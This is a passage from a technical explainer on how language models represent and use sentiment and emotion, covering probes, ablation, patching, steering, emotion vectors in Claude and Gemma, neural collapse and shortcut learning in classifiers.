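Real text also has many hidden variables, and tracking every combination of them would take a very large number of dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether networks avoid tracking every combination. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel and combined the five outputs into a single token at each step, so nothing in the text showed that there were five. Each process needs two dimensions, so tracking the five separately takes 10, while tracking every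 combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

The trained transformers used about 10 dimensions, divided into five subspaces at right angles to one another. This representation loses no information if the processes are independent given the tokens, because multiplying the five posteriors gives the probability of any combination. The researchers then linked the processes so that tracking them separately made predictions worse. The networks still learned to represent the processes separately early in training, and added dimensions only later.

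If the same holds for reviews, sentiment should have a subspace largely separate from those for topic and tense. The separation need not be perfect, because people's opinions depend partly on what they are reviewing.

### Why the 2017 network had a sentiment unit

Radford and colleagues suspected that the gates of their recurrent network favoured storing a concept in a single unit. The formula for the memory cells suggests why, since each cell's value is multiplied by its own forget gate. Suppose a network stores a sentiment value of 0.80 in one cell with a forget gate of 0.99. After 20 bytes, 0.65 remains. If the network instead spreads the value equally over two cells, each starts with 0.57. With forget gates of 0.99 and 0.90, they hold 0.46 and 0.07 after 20 bytes. The value along the original direction has fallen to 0.38, and the difference between the cells has created a false signal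 of 0.28 along another direction.

The network could avoid this by learning the same gate values for both cells, but it would have to keep them matched at every byte, which isn't necessary when one cell holds the value. Reordering the units of such a network or reversing their signs can leave its predictions unchanged, as the reversed sentiment units in some copies show. Rotating the units, meaning replacing each with a mixture of several, generally changes the predictions because the gates then act on the mixtures. Hong's result doesn't conflict with this because it concerns only the last step, from internal numbers to token scores.

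This explanation is an inference from the design, and nobody seems to have tested it by comparing networks with and without separate gates. It also can't explain why Donnelly and Roegiest found so much information about sentiment in the other units.

The main internal channel of a transformer is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it through a table of weights and adds its output back. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting those tables to match would leave the network's predictions essentially unchanged. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, conclude that there is no reason to expect concepts to line up with single entries of the stream, apart from quirks of optimisation. A search for a sentiment unit in the stream could therefore fail even if the transformer represents sentiment well. Many of the transformer's layers also contain neurons,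 and a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. These neurons, like the gates of a recurrent network, are more likely to have individual meanings.

### More concepts than units

A network may also need to represent more concepts than it has units. It can do this through superposition, in which concepts share the same units and their directions overlap slightly. With two units, for example, three directions can lie at 120 degrees to one another. Setting the value along one of them to 1 then produces a false reading of −0.5 along each of the other two. With 4,096 units, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so the network could hold far more than 4,096 concepts with little interference, as long as few are active at once.

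Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, linear probes restricted to a few neurons, to look for superposition. If a probe works well with one neuron, that neuron nearly represents the property by itself, whereas a property that takes several neurons to detect is spread across them. They tested more than 100 properties in seven models of the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

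In early layers, many neurons each responded to unrelated word sequences, and the models represented compounds such as "social security" with combinations of these neurons. In middle layers, single neurons seemed to be dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as whether the text was Python code, though Gurnee and colleagues could not prove that any neuron responds to only one property. Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average, but the trend varied. As models grew, some properties gained a dedicated neuron, and others split into more specific properties.

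They did not test sentiment, but they cite experiments on small artificial networks in which the most common and important features got dedicated units and rarer ones shared units. In a network trained only on product reviews, sentiment is both common and important. That could be a second reason, besides the gates, for the sentiment unit found in 2017. In a model trained on all kinds of text, sentiment competes with many more concepts for units.

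### Text alone doesn't fix the set of concepts

Even if a network represents everything that text reveals about the writer, that information can be divided into concepts in more than one way. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that unsupervised learning can't single out one set of separate factors without assumptions about the model and the data.

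Suppose half of all reviews are favourable, half are about books and half about films, and sentiment is independent of topic. We can define a new property, "match", that is true of favourable book reviews and unfavourable film reviews. Match is also true of half the reviews and independent of sentiment, and if we know a review's sentiment and match, we can work out its topic. Any model that describes the reviews using sentiment and topic can therefore be rewritten to use sentiment and match, and it will give every review the same probability. No number of reviews can show that topic, rather than match, is the real factor.

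An extra assumption can decide between the two descriptions, for instance that most words depend on only one factor. "Chapter" depends only on topic, but if the factors were sentiment and match, it would depend on both. A network can have such a preference built in. One candidate is the tendency Shai and colleagues found for networks to track hidden processes separately.

The theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am* leaves the same gap, because the table A mixes the log posteriors of all the concepts and the theorem doesn't provide a way to undo the mixing from the network's numbers alone. Researchers usually work around this with labels or paired texts, which identify the difference to look for.

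Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to undo it without labels. They first simplify the formula so that it contains a log posterior for each concept rather than for each combination of concepts. For 20 concepts with two values each, this reduces the number of log posteriors from more than a million to 40. The simplified formula requires the text to leave almost no uncertainty about any concept, so, like the earlier theorem, it has difficulty with ambiguous text.

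Many different mixtures would produce the same internal numbers, so Liu and colleagues assume sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are present in any one text. They have to apply this assumption to the probabilities instead of their logarithms, because a concept that is certainly present has a log probability of zero. They report better results than with sparse autoencoders, a common tool that rewrites a network's internal numbers as combinations of a few active features. They checked which concepts the method had recovered by comparing its output with linear probes trained on labelled pairs of texts. They warn that if there are more concepts than internal numbers, several sparse solutions may fit equally well, and some may capture only noise.

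## Evidence that language models use their representation of sentiment

A network can contain information that does not affect its output. Suppose units A and B in the last layer both have high activations after favourable reviews, but every output weight on unit B is zero. A linear probe could read the sentiment from either unit, yet changing unit B would not change any prediction. To find out whether a network uses a unit or a direction, researchers have to change it while the network runs and see whether the output changes.

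### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed by learning sentiment from the labels on its training words. If a network's internal numbers identify each word, the probe can learn that "superb" is positive and "dreary" is negative, even if the network does not group positive words together.

Researchers can test for this with a control task, a method that *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* credits to Hewitt and Liang. They give each word an arbitrary label, for example by tossing a coin, and train the same kind of probe to reproduce those labels. The network can't have learned the coin tosses, so any accuracy above 50% comes from the probe memorising words. A probe's 90% accuracy on sentiment would be weak evidence that the network represents sentiment if the probe also scored 85% on the coin tosses. If it scored only 55% on them, most of its success on sentiment would come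 from the way the network arranges its numbers.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The toy network from earlier had three units with values 0.5, −0.5 and 0.9, and a direction with weights 0.6, −0.8 and 0. The value along the direction was 0.7.

To ablate the direction, a researcher subtracts 0.7 times its weights from the units' values, which leaves 0.08, 0.06 and 0.9 and makes the value along the direction zero. The rest of the network then runs on the altered numbers, and the researcher measures how much worse the output becomes. Mean ablation instead sets the value along the direction to its average over many texts, which keeps the numbers closer to what later layers normally receive.

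In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two texts, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", and records their values along the sentiment direction, say 0.7 for "great" and −0.4 for "terrible". The researcher then runs the network on the "terrible" text again, adding 1.1 times the direction to raise the value to 0.7. Everything else still comes from the "terrible" text. If the network now predicts a favourable ending, changing this one value was enough to change its prediction.

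In steering, a researcher adds a fixed multiple of the direction at every token, or at chosen tokens, and observes what the model writes or chooses. Holding the 2017 sentiment unit at 1 or −1 was a similar intervention. Adding 2 in the toy network would raise the value from 0.7 to 2.7, which the network may never produce by itself. A change in the output would show that the network is sensitive to the direction, but not how much it depends on the direction in normal use, which ablation tests better.

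### A sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used all three interventions on transformers from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. These models had only been pretrained, not trained to classify sentiment.

The researchers looked for a sentiment direction with short made-up reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They recorded the model's internal numbers at the adjective and calculated a direction from them in five ways:

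- The difference of averages subtracts the average for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones.
- The linear probe's weights are themselves a direction.
- K-means sorts the recorded numbers into two clusters without using labels, and the direction runs from one centre to the other.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the recorded numbers vary most, also without labels.
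- Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the direction for which patching changes the model's output most.

In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the cosines between these five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Their cosines with a random direction were at most 0.02. K-means and PCA probably found sentiment without labels because the researchers had chosen adjectives that differed mainly in sentiment. Ordinary text could vary most in something else.

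The direction also worked on text very unlike the made-up reviews. The researchers searched web pages for words with extremely high or low values along it and asked GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to classify their sentiment. Depending on the method, 78 to 89 percent of GPT-4's classifications matched the direction. In a Pythia model, a direction found from English adjectives also picked out favourable and unfavourable words in the French translation of *Harry Potter*.

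Tigges and colleagues also tested negation, which a fixed score for each word can't account for. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the values at "fail" and "doubt" changed from negative in GPT-2's first layers to positive a few layers later, and the value at "like" changed from positive to negative. Across 27 such examples, the value changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the method. The later layers had therefore combined the word with its context.

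To test whether the model uses the direction, the researchers used phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. They kept phrases that the model already classified correctly and made 460 pairs with opposite sentiment and equal length. In a single layer, they replaced one phrase's value along the direction with the other's. The table shows how often the model's answer flipped, using the best layer for each method.

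| Direction | Made-up reviews | Treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it looks for the direction that changes the output most. Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit and can push the model's internal numbers outside their normal range. But the search used only the made-up reviews, so its 53.5% flip rate on real phrases can't come from fitting those phrases. The flip rate on Treebank phrases fell to 49.0% with two directions and 39.4% with three, probably because the extra directions fitted peculiarities of the made-up reviews.

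The other directions flipped only 12 to 17 percent of answers on real phrases, although all five had looked similar by cosine. Even at a cosine of 0.87, two directions are about 30 degrees apart, and the difference may strongly affect the later layers. A direction that reads out sentiment well is not necessarily the best one for changing the model's behavior.

The ablation test used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and Treebank sentences that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction at every token and in every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

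Tigges and colleagues repeated the ablation on whole IMDB reviews in a revised version of the work, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024). Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, where chance is 50%, so the model lost 86% of its above-chance accuracy. The model therefore depended on this direction for most of its ability to classify film reviews. The remaining above-chance accuracy must have come from elsewhere, such as other directions or parts of the network that compensate for the ablation.

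The researchers also steered GPT-2 as it continued an enthusiastic film review. The more of the sentiment direction they subtracted, the more negative the continuation became, and the text stayed coherent. Unlike the classification tests, this experiment used the model for the task it was trained on, continuing text.

### How punctuation comes to store sentiment

Commas have no sentiment of their own, but when Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, the model's accuracy on the Treebank sentences fell from 100% to 82%. The model lost 36% of its accuracy above chance, nearly half of what it lost when they removed the direction everywhere.

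Transformers move information between tokens using components called attention heads. At each token, a head gives a weight to every token so far. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors it has computed for those tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token. In "Jack loves parties, and joins them whenever possible", a head at the comma can give most of its weight to "loves" and so add a representation of positive sentiment to the residual stream there. When the model later continues "Jack feels very", another head can retrieve that representation from the comma.

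The model learned to store a summary of the clause at the comma without being programmed to. The numbers at the comma contribute to the prediction after "very", so backpropagation also adjusts the weights that computed them. A comma is probably a useful place to store a summary because it comes after the clause. These models can use only the tokens so far, so the numbers at the comma can reflect both "loves" and "parties", while those at "loves" can't reflect "parties". The comma also has little meaning of its own to represent.

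To measure the effect, the researchers used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". The researchers patched in value vectors from a version of the story with the preferences reversed, and held the attention weights fixed so that the heads could not shift their weight away from the patched tokens. Patching everything reduced the gap between the scores of "excited" and "nervous" by 75 percent. Patching only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37 percent, about as much as patching only the words before the punctuation, which reduced it by 38 percent.

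The model relied more on punctuation when the relevant clause was further back. With no extra text between the preference and the question, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between, it had 1.15 times the effect.

In another ablation, replacing the whole list of numbers at each comma with an average lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one point more than removing the sentiment direction alone. This suggests that the commas contributed little to the task besides sentiment. The researchers found similar summaries in models from the Gemma, Qwen and StableLM families.

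### One shared direction, but many differences

Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction might combine several more specific kinds of sentiment. They also found a second direction for how emotional a word is, whether positive or negative. Adding the two gives a direction for positive words, and subtracting the first from the second gives a direction for negative words. They therefore couldn't tell whether the model has one scale from negative to positive or a separate direction for each, because both descriptions fit the same data.

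Du and colleagues examined how much of the difference between a model's representations of good and bad news a single direction misses. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of good-news and bad-news texts about 221 events, in four tones, such as formal and casual, and for four audiences, such as specialists and children. They calculated a shared sentiment direction from 155 of the events and tested it on 33 others. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, this direction closely matched the average good-minus-bad difference on the test events, with a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975. However, it typically accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared difference between the two texts in a pair.

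Both results can be true because averaging shrinks whatever varies from pair to pair. Suppose each difference has a shared part of length 1 and a perpendicular part of length 2 whose direction is random for each pair. The shared part then makes up 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, of the squared length in a single pair. If we average 33 differences, the shared part still has length 1, but the random part shrinks to about 2/√33, or 0.35. The cosine between the average and the shared direction is then 1/√(1 + 0.35²), or about 0.94.

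After removing the shared direction in the real models, Du and colleagues could still identify a text's tone or audience from the remaining difference between good and bad news, more accurately than when they shuffled the labels. The models therefore represent the difference between good and bad news somewhat differently in a formal text than in a casual one.

They also steered Llama with directions for tone, after removing any overlap with the sentiment direction. GPT-4o judged that the steered text matched the intended tone better than the control text in 92.8% of comparisons. The outcome stayed good or bad as requested in 150 of 152 texts. Steering can therefore change the tone largely without changing the sentiment. But the researchers didn't steer or ablate the sentiment direction itself, so their work is stronger evidence about how Llama represents sentiment than about how it uses that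 representation.

The share of 17 to 30 percent also doesn't measure how important the direction is. Two texts about a restaurant differ in many words, and the model represents those words too, so the direction may account for only a small part of the difference between the texts. That part can still determine the sentiment of the next word if the later layers depend mainly on it. A direction like this could therefore support most of the model's accuracy on sentiment, as one does in Pythia.

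### Emotion directions and a stricter control

Sentiment is coarser than emotion, since anger and sadness are both negative. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compares the two in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights. The researchers used texts labelled by emotion to calculate directions for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. They then subtracted the average of the four negative directions from the average of the four positive ones. They compared the result with a sentiment direction calculated from labelled reviews and tweets.

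At first the emotion vectors hardly matched the sentiment direction, with cosines between 0.04 and 0.23. A single direction accounted for 99 percent of the variation in emotionally neutral text, and when the researchers removed it from the emotion vectors, the cosines rose to between 0.55 and 0.72. Together, the emotion directions accounted for 41 to 67 percent of the squared length of the sentiment direction, while random directions accounted for about 1 percent or less.

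A probe that received only the eight emotion scores classified the sentiment of tweets with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one. With random directions, it reached 53% to 54%. The emotion directions therefore contain sentiment information, but again, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the models use it.

The ablation results depend heavily on the control. Removing all the emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one point. But removing the emotion directions also changed much more of the models' activity (4.7 and 8.1 percent of the squared length of the internal numbers) than removing random directions did (0.8 and 0.35 percent). Removing a larger part of a network's activity may do more damage regardless of what that part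 represents.

The researchers therefore removed only a fraction of the emotion component, so that this change was the same size as removing random directions. Removing emotion then caused a larger loss than removing random directions, by 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. On film reviews the difference was about 0.6 points in both models, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. For the larger model on tweets, the difference was statistically significant under one standard correction but not under another.

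This weakens other comparisons with random directions, including those in GPT-2 and Pythia. A random direction usually holds little of a network's activity, so removing it or patching along it changes little. But the stricter control may be too strict. Judging from the reported sizes, matching the size of the changes meant removing only about 40 percent of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20 percent in the larger, which left most of the information in place. A fair estimate probably lies between the two results. A better control would remove directions that hold as much activity as the emotion directions but represent something else, such as topic.

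### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most extensive study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic looked for representations of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models.

For each emotion, they asked the model to write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. They then ran the stories through the model, recorded its internal numbers, and averaged them from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for "desperate" is the average over all the stories about desperation minus the average across the emotions. They then removed from each vector the main patterns in how the model's internal numbers vary across emotionally neutral conversations.

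The stories were labelled, since each prompt named the emotion. The researchers used these labels to find and name the vector for "desperate", as they would with a probe. Doing so didn't change Claude's weights, so Claude already had whatever representation the vector picks out.

Sofroniew and colleagues argue that pretraining favours such representations because emotion helps to predict text, much as sentiment helps to predict a review. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on texts with different amounts of emotion.

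The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000. In the model's later layers, the value along the "terrified" vector was higher for the larger dose, although the user expressed no fear.

To test whether the vectors affect Claude's behaviour, the team had it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The gap between two activities' scores indicates how often Claude chooses one over the other. Helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and being trusted with something important scored 2,465.

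They then added an emotion vector at the tokens naming half of the activities and repeated the choices. The "blissful" vector raised the average score of those activities by 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time before, it would choose it about 77 percent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 percent with the "hostile" vector.

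The steering was strong, with an added vector half as long as the model's own internal vectors typically are, compared with at most 5 percent in the Qwen study. Such a large change might have effects that never occur in normal use. But across the 35 vectors the team tried, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how well each vector had matched Claude's preferences before any steering. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so the pattern suggests that Claude normally uses these vectors, or something close to them, when it chooses.

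### How assistants reuse concepts from pretraining

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gone through post-training, so its emotion vectors aren't by themselves evidence of what a model learns from predicting text. Sofroniew and colleagues think the vectors largely come from pretraining. In their account, the model has learned to write the chat assistant as a character, and it does so using what it learned about people from pretraining text.

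The team compared the finished model with its base version, which had only been pretrained. Just before the assistant's reply, the values along the emotion vectors were similar in both models, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training had raised the values for "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful" and "enthusiastic". This suggests that post-training mostly changed when the model uses its emotion concepts. However, the team took the vectors from the finished model and assumed they represented the same concepts in the base version.

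In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) avoided that assumption by calculating new vectors in a base version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights. He had Claude write another 205,200 stories and followed Anthropic's procedure wherever it was published. In both Gemma and Claude, the emotion vectors differed mainly by whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. An emotion's position along this dimension correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports similar correlations, 0.76 and 0.83, for two smaller open models.

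Hollowell's result shows that post-training isn't necessary for such an arrangement. Some of it is already in Gemma's token embeddings, where the correlation with pleasantness is 0.48. A second difference, between intense and calm emotions, appeared in Gemma only with the full list of emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell didn't count it as replicated.

The vectors also don't reliably show where in a text the emotion is. When Hollowell ran ordinary documents through Gemma, 52.6% of the vectors reached their highest value on a numeral, punctuation mark, space or function word. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word in only 9 of 148 cases. This may be partly because the model stores summaries at punctuation and names, but random directions peaked on such tokens even more often. Hollowell didn't steer or ablate anything, so his study doesn't show whether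 the base model uses the vectors. The best evidence that pretrained models use such directions still comes from the work on sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia.

### Representing an emotion and having one

Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call "functional emotions" in Claude, meaning that its representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave like a person influenced by an emotion. They stress that this doesn't imply that Claude feels anything.

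Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even "functional" is too strong a word. In their view, emotions help people interpret situations and reorganise how they respond. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about the threat and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They accept that Claude interprets situations in a way that partly resembles human emotion, but see no such reorganisation. On their reading, the vectors affect what Claude writes just as any other information in the context does.

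They also question whether a consistent vector for each emotion is evidence of an emotion. Brain studies have mostly failed to find a fixed pattern of activity for fear or anger, because the activity varies between people and occasions. So they think a vector that is the same every time is more like the meaning of the word "fear" than like being afraid.

Anthropic's findings support part of this criticism. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and Anthropic found no persistent record of how any one character feels. When a text returns to a person mentioned earlier, the model seems to retrieve that person's emotion through attention, whereas human moods don't have to be looked up in this way.

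The claim that Claude's processing isn't reorganised has less support. Goldenberg and Gross infer it from the network's fixed structure and Anthropic's measurements, but they didn't test it. The weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens depend on the model's activations, so an emotion vector could in principle change them even though the structure is fixed. Researchers could test this by steering the model with the "afraid" vector and measuring whether attention becomes concentrated on threatening words, and for how long.

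Both sides agree that Claude represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its output. The argument from prediction gives us no reason to expect more than this. A network that predicts stories has to work out what a frightened character will do next, and a novelist can do that without being frightened. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the same emotion vectors respond to the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant, so a high value along the "afraid" vector may only mean that Claude is processing a message from a frightened person.

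## What training on explicit labels teaches instead

A network trained only to classify passages as positive or negative needs to track much less than one that predicts stories. The predicting network has to track who is frightened, what frightens them and where they are, because any of these can affect a later word.

### What a network can discard

Suppose one review praises a hammock and another praises a kettle, and a careful reader would be 95% sure that each is positive. The best possible label predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for both. It could turn the two reviews into the same internal numbers without raising its loss, because a review affects the loss only through the probability of each label. With two labels, a single number in the last layer is enough to represent both probabilities.

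A text predictor can't treat these reviews as the same. If both continue with "I use it every", the next word is more likely to be "summer" for the hammock and "morning" for the kettle.

The label loss allows a network to discard information about the product, but doesn't reward it for doing so. A classifier that kept every detail of the hammock would have the same loss if it gave the labels the same probabilities. What a network discards therefore depends on how training proceeds.

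### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho studied image classifiers that kept training after they had learned to classify every training image correctly. Training can continue because the loss never quite reaches zero, even when every answer is right.

The team trained 480 networks across three types of architecture and seven image datasets. In the last layer before the labels, the networks' representations of the images in each class converged towards their class average. The class averages also became equally far from the overall average and equally far from one another. With C classes, the cosine between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, approached −1/(C − 1). The researchers named this neural collapse.

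A common measure of collapse divides the variance within classes by the variance between them. Suppose a sentiment classifier's last layer has a single number that averages 2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, so the variance between classes is 4. If the variance within each class is 1, the ratio is 0.25. If the variance within each class shrinks to 0.01, the ratio falls to 0.0025, and very little remains to distinguish one positive review from another.

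*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) lists several simplified models that reproduce the collapse. In some of them, training can freely adjust each example's last-layer numbers. All positive examples have the same label, and the same output weights act on them, so if the numbers can't grow without limit, one set of numbers is best for all of them.

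Full collapse with five sentiment classes would also remove their order. The cosine between any two class averages would be −1/4, so "very negative" would be as far from "negative" as from "very positive".

### What collapse does to reuse

Hui and colleagues give an example with ten equally common kinds of image, five of animals and five of objects. Suppose a network learns only to separate animals from objects, and maps every new image to one of two points. A second classifier that sees only these points can name only one kind of image for each, so its accuracy on the ten kinds is at most 20%. Similarly, a sentiment classifier that had fully collapsed reviews into two points, one positive and one negative, couldn't distinguish four-star reviews from five-star ones, or reviews of hammocks from reviews of kettles.

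They tested a milder version by training a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd from even, and saved copies of it during training. They then trained each copy on 500 other images to recognise all ten digits. The copies that had collapsed more did worse, even though all their weights could change. An experiment with animals and vehicles had the same result. The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer on the first task, so collapse may not be the only cause.

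However, real networks don't collapse completely. Hui and colleagues found that training images often converged on a few points, but new images of the same kinds stayed spread out. The loss of information may also be confined to the end of the network. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared loss functions for classifying images. Networks trained with losses that separated the classes more clearly were more accurate on the original task, but their last-layer numbers were less useful for other tasks. The networks differed noticeably only in their last few layers, and the choice of loss hardly mattered when the whole network was then trained on the new task.

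Collapse can even help when a network has learned many classes. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes a theoretical result by Galanti and colleagues that collapse makes it easier to learn new classes from few examples if there are many original classes, each has many examples, and the new classes come from the same source as the old ones. The odd-and-even test was nearly the opposite case, since it had only two original classes and the new ones subdivided them. Training on positive and negative labels is more like that test.

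Training on labels can also narrow a language model. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) describes how further training on one task can reduce the wide range of information in a pretrained model to what that task needs. *CLSGen* (2026) reports that training a language model only to classify makes the text it generates worse.

Next-token prediction is much less likely to cause this kind of collapse. The conditions that *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists for it include that examples with nearly identical internal numbers belong to the same class and that training continues past zero error. But "The food was" can precede many words, so even a perfect predictor makes errors. Hui and colleagues add that a model trained for less than one pass through its data won't collapse, because it hasn't fitted its training examples closely enough. The 2017 network made only one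 pass through its data.

### How much feedback each method provides

A label with two possible values carries at most 1 bit, so the 6,920 sentence labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank carry at most 6,920 bits. The Amazon reviews contain 38 billion bytes, and at the trained network's loss of 1.12 bits per byte, they carry about 43 billion bits. By this count, the reviews provided about six million times as much feedback as the labels.

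This ratio is misleading, because almost none of the 43 billion bits concern sentiment. An average review has about 460 bytes and takes about 520 bits to encode with the trained network. If sentiment has only two values, at most one of those bits can be about whether the review is favourable. Over 82 million reviews, that is at most 82 million bits, or 0.2% of the total. The rest concern spelling, grammar, products and everything else that affects the text.

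The 43 billion bits are the prediction loss that remained after training, not a measure of what the network learned. Much of that loss comes from choices that no predictor could foresee. The network couldn't have stored 43 billion bits anyway, because its 86 million weights hold less than 3 billion, even at 32 bits each.

The limit of 82 million bits is still about 12,000 times the information in the Treebank labels. A network can also use the same bit to reduce its loss on several words, because a reviewer's opinion affects many words in the review. But nothing in the text identifies that bit as sentiment, whereas the labels record only sentiment.

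### Who decides what "positive" means

A reviewer of a horror novel might write, "Cruel, disgusting and bleak. I slept with the light on for a week, and I've already ordered the sequel."

An annotator who sees only the first sentence of the review would probably label it negative. The same annotator would label the whole review positive if asked whether the writer liked the book, but might label it negative if asked about the feelings the review describes. Whoever writes the instructions decides which of these judgments the network should learn.

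A text predictor has no instruction to follow. Several properties of the review could help it, each with different words:

| Property | Value in this review | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | Unpleasant | "horrible" rather than "charming" |
| Verdict on the book | Favourable | "recommend" rather than "avoid" |
| Enthusiasm | High | "couldn't put it down" rather than "it was fine" |
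| Genre | Horror | "ghost" rather than "recipe" |

The network could represent all four. Star ratings are another candidate, since they are closely related to the verdict, but a three-star review may express mild approval or mix strong praise with strong complaint. The two kinds of review continue differently, so distinguishing them improves prediction.

In most product reviews, an unpleasant tone and an unfavourable verdict go together, so one number can represent both fairly well. Suppose the word after "disgusting, so I'd" is always "avoid" or "recommend". It is "avoid" 90% of the time in ordinary reviews but only 10% in reviews of horror novels, which make up 1% of the total. A network that ignores genre does best by giving "avoid" a probability of 0.892 in every review. Compared with a network that uses genre, it loses about 2.4 bits at each such word in a horror review, but only 0.025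 bits on average over all the reviews. Inferring sentiment in the earlier "happy" example saved up to 0.531 bits, about twenty times as much. Training therefore only weakly pushes the network to separate tone from verdict, even though an unpleasant tone usually goes with a recommendation in the horror reviews.

An instruction doesn't guarantee that a network trained on labels will learn the distinction either. If 1% of 6,920 labelled reviews were about horror novels, the network would have only about 69 examples to learn from. But a developer who noticed the problem could collect more.

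The difference between the two methods may partly explain why a probe on Radford and colleagues' network set a record with two Treebank classes but not with five, a result they found confusing. People who write reviews have opinions, but they don't write with a boundary between "positive" and "very positive" in mind. That boundary comes from the annotators' slider and from the researchers who divided it into classes.

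### Shortcuts and unwanted correlations

Labels specify the answer but not how to reach it. Suppose a network learns sentiment from labelled reviews, and the word "refund" appears almost only in the negative ones. The network can correctly classify most reviews containing "refund" by that word alone. The word is then a shortcut, a feature that matches the labels in the training data but may not match them elsewhere. A network that relies on it would wrongly classify "They offered a refund before I even asked" as negative.

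Shortcuts also slow further learning. When a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to that label's score is −0.5. Once the probability reaches 0.99, the slope is only −0.01, so further training on that review barely changes the network, even if it relied only on the word "refund". The few reviews that contradict the shortcut still have a high loss, but the network may memorise them individually.

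Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, looked for this effect in online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. They treated toxic comments about Black people as a minority group, for which the usual shortcuts fail. In an ordinary classifier, the slopes for the majority of comments soon shrank to almost nothing, and those for the minority group started high but also fell. In a network that learned to predict each comment's words with the label placed in front, the slopes stayed high.

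This second network classifies a comment in the same way that Lipton and colleagues' network rated beer reviews, by choosing the label that makes the text most probable. Li and colleagues compared three ways of training the same architecture:

| What the network learns to predict | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
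| The comment, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

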